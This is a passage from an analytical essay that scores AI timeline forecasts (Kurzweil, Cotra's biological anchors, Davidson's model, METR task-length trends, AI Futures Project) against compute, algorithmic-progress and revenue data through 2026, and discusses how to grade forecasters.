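Kurzweil could reply that he was counting the simple calculations of a neural network, which don't need 16 bits. The RTX 5090 peaks at about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic. At its launch price of $1,999, that was 8.4 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, still only about 1/24 of 2 × 10¹⁶.

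The gap is also growing. Kurzweil's formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ for 2026, about 400 times the AMD card's computing power per dollar. His curve requires growth to keep accelerating, but the price of computing hasn't fallen fast enough to match it.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI looks much more plausible now than it did in 1999, even though his forecast of how much computing power $1,000 would buy was too high by two orders of magnitude. Developers made up the difference by spending far more than $1,000, for example on data centres with 100,000 chips.

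### Why Cotra's date looks too late

Cotra's forecast went wrong in a different place. In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed it on Astral Codex Ten, using a comparison by John Crox of the model's assumptions with newer data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It had grown 10.7-fold, from a 3.6-fold rise in physical training compute and a threefold gain from better algorithms. (The two figures of 3.6 are a coincidence.)

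The forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation. They left out the growing length of training runs, which made a small difference. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year instead of 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

The assumed growth rate has a large effect on the forecast date. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, the one she weights most heavily, is 11.5 orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's training run. Training compute would take about 21 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold per year, and 11 years at 10.7-fold.

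Alexander blames the error on the choice of task. Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, then lowered it. He argues that measured progress is much slower on such easy tasks than at the frontier, because researchers have already found most of the ways to do them with less computing.

Before the outcome was known, two critics had pointed to a weakness in Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. Nostalgebraist noted, almost in passing, that the forecast came from one paper on image classifiers. Hobbhahn expected faster progress than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data.

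The diagnosis is plausible, but the threefold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of sixfold a year for language models, with a range from 1 to 50. If the true rate is near the bottom of that range, algorithmic progress can't explain why AI has advanced faster than Cotra expected, and her estimates of training requirements are more likely to be too high.

### Rerunning Davidson's model

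Crox also reran Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030 for full automation of the economy, compared with about 2040 under Davidson's preferred settings. Astral Codex Ten attributes the change to Epoch AI's growth rates, but those rates alone moved the date only to late 2034.

The rest of the change came from a lower training requirement. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then used Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to reach 100%. This cut the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. The lower requirement alone moved the date to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028, and averaging over faster and slower scenarios gave about 2030.

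The figure of 2.5% is a judgment, and Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. More importantly, he replaced the model's brain-based requirement with one based on what existing systems could do, so the new date doesn't test the old biological estimate.

### Were the anchors right?

Alexander concludes that most of Cotra's method worked. AI improved through more computation, researchers could express better methods as multiples of compute, and the anchors seem to match how far AI has come and how far it still has to go. He thinks correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast date very close to current expectations.

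This argument supports the trend lines better than the anchors. Anyone who extrapolated the growth of compute and assumed any requirement in roughly the right range would have earned the same credit. To show that the anchors added something, Alexander would need evidence that they identified the right range, and his evidence is partly a feeling about how far AI still has to go.

At his threefold annual rate, six years of algorithmic gains multiply GPT-6 Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP by 3⁶, or 729, making it equivalent to 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is well above the lifetime anchor's median but only one-fourteenth of the short-horizon median. The medium-horizon median is 41,000 times higher than Astra's effective total, a gap that would take about four and a half years to close at 10.7-fold annual growth. On these figures, the forecasts from the anchors that Cotra weighted most heavily concern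 the years after 2026 and can't be scored yet.

Multiplying rough guesses doesn't always go badly. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, the typical error in the product is

10^(√5 × 0.301) ≈ 4.7,

which is good enough for a chart that covers dozens of orders of magnitude. But this works only when every factor is nearly right. Horizon length could be wrong by a factor of a million, and no amount of care with the other factors would correct that. It's also unclear why the computation in the brains of ancient worms should tell a developer how much it takes to train a network. If the answer is that it doesn't, averaging it with better anchors adds nothing.

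The middle anchor could be wrong even if the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Cotra's anchors also run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so almost any outcome this century would fall within that range.

### From brains to task lengths

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the full post by AI Futures Project, says the brain-based approach to forecasting has "a surprisingly good track record", especially for Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. But for its own forecast, the project sets the training requirement by extending METR's measurements of task length. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time.

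The two positions are compatible. In 1998 no AI system could do enough useful work to measure a trend, so the brain was one of the few available bases for a forecast. By 2025 systems that could do real tasks had produced several years of results. In the project's view, it is reasonable to extend such a trend for a few years, but not for thirty.

A weakness of the favourable verdict is that it compares old forecasts with the project's own expectations at the time of writing, since human-level AI hadn't yet arrived. If progress stalled until 2050, Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts would look bad and Cotra's would look good.

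Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, is nervous about relying so heavily on task lengths. Nobody knows whether an AI would need to manage tasks of a month or of a hundred years to replace a company's programmers. The people METR timed on longer tasks also tended to be more skilled, and long tasks are very expensive to build and time. The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gives 2029 for fully automated coding if each doubling of task length comes faster than the last, 2034 if the doublings are steady, and 2030 if they are steady at the recent pace of about four months.

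In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that by late 2026 METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the acceleration had already passed the level that Anthropic calls dramatic in its safety policy. In response, AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz disagrees with the project's new estimate but still puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at not far below 50%.

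Naam argues the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which have to be easy to grade, and AI handles much shorter pieces of it. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete internally with 80% success grew far more slowly than the extended METR trend. As with the older charts in FLOP/s, reaching a given number of hours on the axis doesn't guarantee the ability that the number is supposed to represent.

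### Telling a sound method from luck

A few successful dates are weak evidence when many people have made forecasts. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any year of a century, and someone picks a date at random. Ignoring dates near either end, the chance of being within five years is about 10%. With 20 such forecasters, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

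People will remember the forecaster who turns out to be right. The forecasts here weren't random guesses, but they weren't independent either, because the forecasters used similar trends and Kurzweil's data include Moravec's. If AI reaches human level in 2029, several related forecasts will look good because of one event, so they would not be separate successes.

Probability forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Legg's forecast of 50% by 2028 will score 0.25 either way, so it can't be judged a success or a failure by itself. Cotra's model gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030. That forecast will be tested much more strongly, because it will score 0.85 if transformative AI arrives by then and 0.006 if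 it doesn't.

A long list of checked predictions is better still. The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its one-year forecasts, with 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That is enough to estimate its rate of fully correct forecasts at 48%, give or take about 12 percentage points. Even this record needs a comparison, such as how often an informed reader would have got the same predictions right.

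For brain-based forecasts, the best evidence would be success on the steps in between. If the method is sound, developers whose systems reach human level at different times should have used similar amounts of effective compute, close to a figure someone had published beforehand. The method should also do better than one that ignores brains. AI Futures Project provides a useful comparison here. At the end of 2025, leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Extending that to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, takes

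log 5,000 ÷ log 4.1 ≈ 6 years,

which gives the end of 2031. This crude calculation uses no estimate of the brain at all, yet it lands within two years of Crox's date and Kurzweil's. An arrival around 2030 would therefore not do much to show that the brain estimates were right.

### How other forecasters did

Recent short-range forecasts provide many more results for comparison. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Cotra also underestimated progress, but by less than the superforecasters whose inputs moved her model's median to about 2090.

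Most of the forecasters Todd looked at expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. It reached that level in April. Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by the following September. His median prediction for the leading companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may have been too high, though he expects the result to fall within his stated range. The AI 2027 scenario was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace.

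Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he often predicted a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the lower part of the curve, treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a test more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Under steady exponential progress, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.
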